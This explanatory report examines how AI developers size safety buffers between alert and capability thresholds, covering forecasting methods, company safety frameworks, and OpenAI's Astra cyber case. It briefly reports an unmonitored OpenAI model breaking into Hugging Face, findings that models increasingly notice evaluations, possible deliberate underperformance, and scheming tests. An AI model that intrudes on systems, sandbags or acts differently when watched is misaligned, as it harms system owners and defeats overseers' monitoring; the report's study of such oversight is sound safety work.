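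A buffer in compute can trigger a new test before anyone has a score, which is useful if the score stays at zero for a long time. But a fixed multiple of compute does not correspond to a fixed gain in score. In the invented run, for example, each doubling of the data raised the score by more than the one before. A compute buffer also misses improvements that need little compute. METR compared GPT-4's gain from post-training to the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, to GPT-4. A buffer that counted only pretraining compute would have missed that post-training gain entirely.

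A buffer measured in time covers improvements of every kind, including those by outsiders, and can be compared directly with how long safeguards take to prepare. But it fails when progress speeds up. When AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons fell from eight months to 4.7, the growth a six-month buffer had to cover rose from a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. A developer can limit these weaknesses by setting a trigger in each unit and running the fuller assessment as soon as any trigger is reached, though this causes more false alarms.

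### False alarms and missed crossings

A false alarm can trigger a large study of whether the model helps people cause harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such studies can take months to plan, run and analyse. Repeating them for every new version could halt the whole evaluation process. If the projection misses a crossing, a dangerous model goes into use, or sits on poorly protected servers, without the safeguards it needs.

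Let p be the chance that the model will cross the threshold, M the cost of missing that and F the cost of a false alarm. Reacting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F/(F + M)

A one-sided 95% bound corresponds to reacting when p exceeds 5%, which is right if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In the 63% example, where p was between 8% and 9%, a ratio of 11 would be enough to justify reacting. Nobody can calculate M precisely for a cyberattack or an epidemic, but any choice of bound implies some ratio, and a developer who uses the central estimate treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

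A cautious rule also means that most alarms are false. If every case looked like this example, more than nine in ten would be false, and a team that keeps seeing harmless results may stop taking alarms seriously. It is better to make the first response quick and simple than to shrink the buffer. An alarm could first lead to a few days of automated tests, then to a review by outside experts if the result still looks worrying, and only after that to a human study or a pause. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly proposes using human studies of older models to predict how much a new model helps people from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new human studies only as spot checks and on models whose predicted effect passes a preset threshold.

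### Calibrating the buffer with past forecasts

A developer who has made earlier projections can measure the projection error directly instead of estimating it from its components. For each past model, the developer compares a forecast saved before the final test with the result and records the difference in log-odds. These differences include errors in the post-training gain and the choice of curve, which the 63% bound did not include. Suppose that across ten earlier projections, the results were on average 0.3 log-odds higher than forecast, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.6. Correcting the central estimate for this bias and allowing for the small number of forecasts gives an upper bound of about 76%.

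Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, describe a way to get many such errors from existing training runs, which they use for forecasts of loss:

1. Sort the runs along the axis of the forecast, for example by compute.
2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40% and predict the rest.
3. Record the error of each prediction.
4. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat, until it passes 85%.
5. Set the ends of the prediction interval so that 5% of the recorded errors lie beyond each end.

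The more common method is to refit the curve to random resamples of the data and see how much the forecasts vary. Bryant and Liu warn that this underestimates the uncertainty because it measures only the spread of the fitted curve, not the noise in a new result or any constant bias from a formula of the wrong shape. Bryant and Liu's interval can also be wider on one side, which suits a developer who cares mostly about underestimates.

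However, the method assumes that the next error will resemble past ones. Unless the errors are also assumed to be normally distributed, a one-sided 95% bound requires at least 19 past errors, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest underestimate so far. Few developers have finished that many comparable frontier models. Developers can add forecasts for several tests and checkpoints of each model, but these are not independent, since one unexpected change in post-training could make all of a model's forecasts too low. It is also hard to tell whether a bound is working. Even if 95% bounds are perfectly calibrated, there is a 7.5% chance that three or more of 20 results will exceed them.

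The past errors should also come from similar tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) checked its methods against known results on six ordinary benchmarks, then used the best one to forecast scores on benchmarks including Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. Errors on knowledge and mathematics questions may be much smaller than errors on hacking exercises. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tested forecasts of something closer to a dangerous outcome. It used a small set of test queries to predict the highest chance that any of up to 90,000 later queries would produce a given behaviour. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, so a tenfold buffer would still have been too small for some of the remaining 28%.

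## What buffers do company frameworks and the EU Code of Practice set?

By March 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine specified when or how often the company would test its models. Scheduled tests give enough warning only if the buffer between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is at least as large as the growth in capability between tests. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, set numbers for both the testing interval and the buffer, but by July 2026 neither number was in the policy's main text.

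### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for labs that handle dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic committed to pausing training before a model's capabilities exceeded the security measures in place.

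Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give a warning about six times in effective compute before a model reached the level of concern. Anthropic explained that models come in discrete sizes, that testing them during training takes effort, and that serious tests take time because they usually require fine-tuning. A buffer wider than the interval between tests would allow training to continue during testing.

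Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold, so training goes on as planned. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown fourfold, which leaves

6/4 = 1.5

In this worst case, when the second test detects that the model has crossed the alert threshold, the model would reach the capability threshold with only 1.5 times its current effective compute. If it had crossed the alert threshold midway between the two tests on a logarithmic scale, that figure would be 3 times.

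The invented run shows what this means for a score. Within one run, compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the capability threshold is 60% and training continues for long enough, the formulas give:

| Training tokens (trillions) | Score | Position in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 5% | Alert threshold, a factor of 6 below the capability threshold |
| 34 | 45% | Next test after a fourfold rise, a factor of 1.5 below |
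| 52 | 60% | Capability threshold |

A model could score just under 5% in one test and 45% in the next without anyone breaking the rule. In log-odds, the sixfold buffer is about 3.3 here, less than the 3.75 that the same run needed in the earlier example, where the next test came only after post-training.

The remaining factor of 1.5 also limits how long training can continue during the tests. At a constant rate of computation, a run that has lasted 60 days reaches that limit after another 30 days. That is enough time for an assessment of a couple of weeks, but not for a large human study.

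Modest errors could use up the rest of the buffer. If the midpoint of the curve from loss to score were 1.81 instead of 1.80, the invented run would reach 60% after 37 trillion tokens rather than 52 trillion, a 1.4-fold difference. Skipping the cooldown would cause a larger error. At 10 trillion tokens, the undecayed checkpoint has the same loss as a finished model trained on only 4.2 trillion, so testers would underestimate its effective compute by a factor of 2.4. Most of the post-training improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

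Anthropic had partly allowed for this. It promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them and to use close to its best elicitation methods. Its definition of ASL-3 also included anything the model could do after further post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. The buffer therefore mainly had to cover methods the testers did not know about or had no time to apply. For more dangerous levels, Anthropic suggested it might give checkpoints the full fine-tuning, widen the buffer or test at every twofold rise. With a sixfold buffer, testing at every twofold rise would leave a factor of three even in the worst case.

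### Turning a multiple of compute into an alarm

Testers can't measure a sixfold buffer directly. For autonomous replication, Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, each intended to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic counted a single success as a pass because it expected that if a model succeeded 10% of the time, developers could easily make it much more reliable. It described the 50% threshold as a conservative choice that implemented the buffer.

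This alarm is quite sensitive. If a model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing each task and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, which triggers the alarm. At 5% per attempt, the chance of an alarm is still 32%. Whether the alarm goes off at half, a sixth or a twentieth of the dangerous level of compute depends on how quickly success on these tasks rises with training, which only a scaling law for the tasks themselves could establish.

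Measuring effective compute has a similar weakness. Anthropic's definition covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track them. A developer who measured fourfold rises in effective compute by loss alone might have found little reason to run a new test between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, whose losses were similar. The extra test every three months protected against this.

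Anthropic also set out how it would respond to an alarm. If the security measures for the next level were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate whether it had designed the test too cautiously. If the buffer was wider than sixfold and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests before it resumed training. If the model was close, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

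Before each run, Anthropic would also forecast the model's capabilities, including the chance that it would reach the next level. The forecasts would inform executives and the board but not bind them. For example, a forecast 30% chance of reaching ASL-3 would not by itself have stopped a run, but a test result above the alert threshold would have.

### What replaced the numbers

For more than two years, Anthropic maintained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reaffirmed this commitment, and version 2.2 (May 2025) restated it.

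Anthropic changed its approach in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the last of four smaller revisions made by July, sets no compute interval for tests and no numerical buffer in its main text. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

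The reports cover models in public use, and models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. These duties begin when a model goes into use, so a checkpoint that is still in training and not in use does not trigger a report, even if its scores are rising fast. Anthropic may well test such checkpoints, but the policy no longer sets a testing schedule that outsiders can hold it to.

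Version 3.4 does contain an example that shows how well a fixed reporting period would work. To explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress, Anthropic imagines a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. These two rates would give the following growth between reports:

| Growth in effective compute per year | In three months | In six months |
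|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |

At the slower rate, a fourfold rise would take almost eight months, so a six-monthly report would come sooner than a test under the old compute interval. But the first policy also required a test every three months, so a six-month schedule is still looser than the old rules as a whole. At the faster rate, a model could pass through an entire sixfold buffer between two reports. A time-based schedule needs shorter intervals when progress is faster, and the off-cycle analyses provide them only if the company recognises the jump.

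One of Anthropic's two reasons for the new approach is a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, and if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. GovAI, a research organisation, contrasts this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* with the first version of the policy, in which Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

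The other reason is more relevant to the buffer. Anthropic says it can't currently specify in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of setting fixed requirements for each level.

Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, which is when it has or is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then hold back until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. It could therefore pause in response to a worrying projection, but outsiders can't predict when it would.

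Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still uses projections. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is probably due in large part to automation. Since an expectation is enough, the company could act before the doubling appears in any score. Anthropic adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements "may be sensible". These would work as alert thresholds, but the policy does not define them.

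### OpenAI's levels and the announced rewrite

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. As METR quotes the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that risk was high or below. OpenAI argued that watching the gradations would help it "get in front of escalating threats". A lower grade can thus serve as a warning of the next one, but the distance between them depends on how OpenAI worded the grades and is not a fixed amount of compute or time.

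The second version of OpenAI's framework has only two thresholds, High and Critical, according to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before deployment and appropriate security during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

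The Critical rule makes projection from checkpoints especially important. If a model crosses the threshold during training, the safeguards must already be running or the company has to stop. A developer could use the High threshold as the alert, but that helps only if it can build the extra safeguards before the model gets from High to Critical.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The failure was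 therefore partly a projection error, and a wider buffer might have led the company to start monitoring earlier.

OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost and is mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This kind of rule depends less on an exact forecast because the developer only has to recognise that a new model is at least as capable as an older one. An unnecessary alarm uses extra computing time but doesn't halt the run.

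The old framework stayed in use during the rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI used it in *Path to Astra* to place Astra at the Critical level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. That framework may or may not be the rewritten Preparedness Framework.

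Requiring a safety case before each stage of training would change the role of the buffer. Training would stop unless the developer could show that the next stage will stay within limits, whereas a system of alarms lets training continue until a test exceeds the alert threshold. Uncertainty about the projection would therefore count against going ahead.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would replace some of this company-by-company judgement. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that common standards are meant to keep developers who put safety first from falling behind their competitors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning unilateral commitments, but OpenAI concludes that companies should agree on measurable thresholds.

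### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. To set each level, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. According to METR, version 2.0 of the framework has levels for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, while version 3.0 has levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment.

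When progress speeds up, as it did on AISI's cyber tests, a previously safe buffer between the alert threshold and a critical level can become too small. The developer then has to lower the alert threshold or test more often, even if the critical level has not changed.

The critical level should stay fixed, or the buffer becomes meaningless. If a company judged a model only by what it adds to the AI tools people already have, each new release would raise the baseline, and the threshold would drift upwards. The frameworks that METR compares fix the baseline to avoid this. DeepMind measures its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's reason, given in its first policy, is that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models does not make it acceptable for its own models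 to pose one.

### The EU Code's safety margin

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU AI Act, calls the buffer a safety margin. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, agree to define tiers for each severe risk. According to the wording METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, possibly along with other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model passes its highest tier has to define another.

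METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might put the Code into practice. METR drew mainly on the Code but warns that the template may not fully comply with it, and its numbers are only examples. In the template, the safety margin for each risk allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may improve after the test.
- The test may have missed some of its ability, which the developer can perhaps judge from past cases.
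- The safeguards may fail, for instance because users find a way around them.

The sizing rule for buffers also includes improvement after the test and missed ability, but not safeguard failure. Safeguard failure matters here because the template applies the margin to the overall decision about whether a risk is acceptable. A developer whose safeguards are easy to circumvent would therefore need a wider margin even if its capability forecast were perfect.

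During training, the template calls for lighter, possibly automated evaluations at trigger points. One trigger is growth in compute, and METR gives the example of testing at each doubling of effective compute. Other triggers are the end of each post-training phase, giving new teams access to the model, giving the model new tools, using it for important internal work, and new abilities on benchmarks. The full assessment comes before release and whenever the model has changed materially or is about to. Triggers tied to stages of training can catch changes that a compute interval misses, such as the jump in software repair that Qin and colleagues saw within a single stage of pretraining.

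The template also allows a lighter process for a model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model" on relevant quick benchmarks. The reference model must itself have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This condition prevents a company from approving a series of slightly stronger models by comparing each one only with its predecessor.

For each risk, the developer then estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. METR suggests giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date, along with the assumptions behind them. These estimates are meant to help the developer have the right safeguards ready before they are needed. The 10th percentile is probably the most useful for this, because a company that prepares for the median date will be late about half the time.

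METR's example of a cyber tier shows how hard such forecasts are. A model reaches the tier if it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate and at no more than the cost of human experts. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 16-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Eight hours is 4.9 doublings from 16 minutes, which would take 39 months at AISI's original rate and 23 months at its revised one. Yet Claude Mythos Preview, one of the next two models AISI reported on, solved every task of that length. The median of a forecast from either trend would have been much too late.

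### Forecasting the compute at which a model crosses the threshold

METR has also written a template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for companies whose models are behind the frontier. The developer first runs benchmarks that take few resources and compares the results with two sets of scores. One set marks the general abilities of frontier models at an earlier date, such as early 2024. The other is set well below the scores of experts and reference models on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The developer also fits scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed these scores, and shares the forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

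Stricter rules apply if a model exceeds any of the scores or is specially trained on chemical or biological data. The developer must then run a full capability evaluation and repeat it within six months, or sooner for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated. Before scaling up its leading model, the developer must write a safety case that uses test results and scaling laws to show that the next stage won't cross a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case, and training may then continue only as far as it allows.

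A forecast in compute is easy to compare with the training plan. In the invented run, pretraining alone would take the model to 60% after 52 trillion tokens, 2.6 times the planned 20 trillion. If post-training adds 0.80 in log-odds, as in the earlier example, the model would reach 60% with only 30 trillion tokens of pretraining, 1.5 times the plan. If the midpoint of the curve from loss to score is also 1.81 instead of 1.80, it would need only about 22.5 trillion. That leaves a margin of about 12% over the plan, which is hard to defend in a safety case with a forecast of this kind.

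METR also asks the developer to publish two sets of scores for its frontier models. Early warning thresholds are scores below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the hazardous level. Hazardous capability indicators are its best estimate of how a model at that level would score. The buffer is the difference between the two, so anyone could calculate it from the published scores.

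For instance, METR's reference scores for BioLP-Bench, a test of how well models understand laboratory protocols, are 38.4% for the average expert and 20% for GPT-4o. If a developer used these as the hazardous level and the early warning threshold, the buffer would be 0.91 in log-odds. In the earlier example, even the halfway test with the shorter gap needed a buffer of 2.00, which here would put the early warning threshold at about 8%. The tests and models differ, so the figures can't be transferred directly, but an outsider could at least ask the developer why 0.91 was enough.

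### Can outsiders check the buffers?

METR's count of what company frameworks contain gives only limited reassurance. Both the March and December 2025 editions found a testing schedule in nine of the twelve frameworks, though by December Meta had joined the nine and xAI had dropped out. METR found commitments to full elicitation in only seven, which matters because weak elicitation uses up the buffer before training continues. The count does not show whether the testing intervals are short enough, and a safety buffer is not among the nine elements METR looked for.

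Graders who looked at quality were more critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only 25% for explaining how it accounts for later enhancements. That score is effectively a grade for part of the buffer, because nobody can judge whether a company's alert threshold is low enough unless the company explains how much improvement it expects after a test.

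Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough evidence and whether its analysis is sound. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. For example, it could establish that a report appeared on time, but would not cover whether a model had come too close to a threshold before anyone tested it.

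Companies have some good reasons to avoid fixed numbers. METR quotes Microsoft as preferring qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility across models and contexts while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. A precise buffer can also give false confidence. The sixfold figure depended on a measure of effective compute that could miss post-training and on tests with no established relationship to compute. Finally, a company that finds its alert threshold was far too low should be able to change it without appearing to break a promise.

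*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the author thinks readers of the earlier commitments could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

Flexibility, however, requires outsiders to trust the company's judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in their views of good risk assessment. The law may also discourage precise buffers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but in the passage METR quotes, developers describe their own thresholds. A company that writes a sixfold buffer into its framework could break the law by failing to maintain it, and would run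 much less risk by promising an "appropriate" margin.

A developer can be precise and still stay flexible if it publishes its test interval, its alert threshold and the growth it expects between tests, and explains any later changes to them. Anthropic's first policy worked roughly this way, since it provided for new tests if the buffer turned out to be wider than intended. Publishing these figures would let outsiders compare each forecast with the next result and see whether the buffer had been wide enough, which they can't do if the developer promises only to use good judgement.

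## What have developers reported from tests on unfinished models?

In August 2026, OpenAI warned that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and 25 days later it confirmed that Astra had. Neither announcement included a numerical forecast that outsiders could compare with the result. Unlike most research on scaling laws, the Astra case involves real dangerous capability evaluations, but OpenAI published mainly verdicts and short descriptions. Most of the other evidence in this section also comes from OpenAI and its outside assessors, so it doesn't show how Anthropic or Google DeepMind report on their checkpoints.

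### Choosing which runs to test

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes how its member companies decide which training runs to assess. Companies with several research groups may start with a compute threshold and skip the assessment for runs below it, unless the model is specialised in a way that could be dangerous, such as by training mainly on biological sequence data.

For other runs, researchers and assessors look for signs that a jump in capability is likely, such as a planned launch in the company's strongest product line, a major algorithmic improvement or a large compute budget. These signs apply to post-training runs as well as pretraining. Models that the company expects to stay well below the frontier on general reasoning and practical tasks usually skip the full assessment. If the assessors expect a model to go well beyond the frontier, they may work out the possible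 threats before training starts and recommend extra monitoring or changes to the training data.

The developer has to make this selection before there are any checkpoints to test, so the selection is also a projection. OpenAI made a similar projection error when it underestimated a model and left it unmonitored. That model later broke into Hugging Face. A fixed compute threshold also provides less of a safety margin as algorithms improve.

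### Watching for a jump during training

During a training run, developers can use quick automated tests, which the Forum calls leading indicators, to decide whether a model needs closer study. These include perplexity on scientific or technical text, and ordinary benchmarks that the new model is unlikely to saturate. Some developers had begun to build dashboards that show these indicators in real time, though this was not yet established practice in 2025. Others were exploring partial credit and tasks of graduated difficulty.

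The Forum considers a significant departure from the pattern of earlier models informative but does not define how large it must be. A developer could use a prediction interval to decide. In the earlier example of a hacking test, the trend across finished models predicted a score of 41% for the next one, with an 80% interval from 26% to 58%. A finished model that scored 65% would be above that interval.

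A checkpoint that scored 30% halfway through pretraining would fall inside the same interval and look ordinary. But in the invented run, the rest of pretraining and post-training together raised the log-odds by 2.21, and the same gain would take this model from 30% to about 80%. The developer therefore has to compare the checkpoint with earlier models at the same point in their training. The Forum lists comparing models at similar stages of development as a good practice, but this requires the developer to have kept the old checkpoints or their scores.

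If the indicators improve only slightly and predictably, the developer can keep its normal testing schedule. A large jump in a risky area may call for immediate investigation and, if further tests confirm it, tighter security for the rest of training. An unexpectedly low score may also warrant investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Some new abilities, such as operating a computer, may need separate tests, since a model can gain them while scoring lower on traditional benchmarks.

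More thorough tests may then follow near the end of development. Some developers also put safeguards in place that would be sufficient for any likely result, and finish the detailed tests while a limited group uses the model. This reduces the need for an exact forecast, since the developer only has to know how capable the model could plausibly be. The Forum's guidance does not set an interval between tests, unlike Anthropic's original rule, which required testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute.

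### What is public about the checkpoints

OpenAI has been giving unfinished models to outside testers since at least 2025. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it reported that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model, as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison that included pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. Scheming is when a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed the usual safety restrictions.

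| Model | Tester | Versions | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Several outside groups | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Key risks |
| GPT-5 | Several outside groups | Early checkpoints | Autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research | Released model, pre-release checkpoints and recent models | Deception, scheming and sabotage |
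| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Length of software tasks |

The published conclusions are of little use to a forecaster. OpenAI concluded that o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in any of three risk areas, but this does not show how close the models came or how much they had improved since the early checkpoints. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with, but this is also a single judgement rather than a series of scores.

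METR could not give a simple number for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, even for the finished model, because the result depended heavily on how METR chose to analyse the data. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

Apollo and OpenAI compared an early and a late checkpoint from one experimental reinforcement learning run to study whether models notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* summarises the work and concludes that this awareness increases with training. In a separate comparison, o4-mini explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 0.9% of samples before training against scheming and 5.5% afterwards. For o3, the figure rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Models may also notice a test without writing about it, so the true rates of awareness could be higher.

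If a model gets better at noticing tests during training and behaves differently when it notices one, the curve through its checkpoint scores will bend. Apollo warns that greater awareness of being tested could explain some of the fall in misbehaviour after training against scheming.

### Astra from warning to confirmation

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In early August, internal tests of Astra indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on the test results and expert assessments.

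A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security controls a Critical model would require. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The pause suggests that the warning came too late for OpenAI to put the security controls in place without interrupting work. A wider safety buffer would have given the company more time to prepare them.

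OpenAI's training delays can't all be attributed to Astra's cyber scores. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It kept some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. But OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers or closely related material in its training data (contamination), so it built a newer test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. These had been disclosed more recently, so Astra was less likely to have trained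 on them.

On the newer test, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. These results came from a version with the access OpenAI gives approved security professionals, not from the default product.

The expert-led assessments were closer to the definition of the Critical level. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also linked several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI still had to judge whether these successes, together with the benchmark results, showed that Astra could attack "many" such systems.

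### Why a perfect score can't be extrapolated

A model that scores 100% can do the hardest task in the test, but the score doesn't show how much more it could do. Suppose three checkpoints score 80%, 95% and then 100% on an exploit test. The first two scores have log-odds of 1.39 and 2.94, but the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the third checkpoint may be slightly or vastly better than the second. A fourth checkpoint would also score 100%, so the curve would look flat even if the model were still improving quickly.

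If the forecaster leaves out the perfect score, only two points remain, and a line through two points always fits exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the trend is linear. Contamination may also have distorted those two scores. If a model trains on published accounts of the vulnerabilities, its score can rise because it remembers more exploits, not because it has become better at writing new ones. Remembered exploits are still dangerous to anyone who hasn't updated their software, but they are little evidence of how well the model could attack unknown flaws.

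The newer test avoids much of the contamination, but 20 tasks are too few for a precise forecast. If a checkpoint solved ten of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could easily be from 30% to 70%. The uncertainty is probably greater because all 20 vulnerabilities are in the same piece of software. A test this small can reveal a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but it can't measure how much the success rate changes between neighbouring checkpoints. OpenAI would have to run the test on Astra's earlier checkpoints too to get even a rough curve.

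### A provisional judgement

In its August warning, OpenAI did not identify the checkpoint it had tested or give a probability that the finished model would be Critical. The September confirmation did not include a curve from earlier checkpoints. Outsiders therefore can't measure projection error in this case, though they can for the GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts.

The confirmation also isn't evidence that OpenAI can forecast accurately. OpenAI's statement on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical would still have been true if Astra had turned out to be only High. It served as a warning, much like an upper prediction bound that crosses the capability threshold.

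It is also unclear how much Astra improved between the two announcements. OpenAI attributed its firmer conclusion to more evidence and additional evaluations, so the model may have been equally capable on both dates. If so, the 25 days were mainly the time OpenAI needed to reach a confident judgement. That is longer than the couple of weeks the Forum expects for a bottleneck assessment, and a developer planning its safety buffer should probably allow for the longer period.

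### Disagreement about a finished model

A forecast is hard to check if testers disagree about the final model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports such a disagreement about GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and made small net progress at the Critical level. Two outside evaluators also tested it. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found improvements on some tests and declines on others. For cyberattacks, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but the security firm Irregular measured no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

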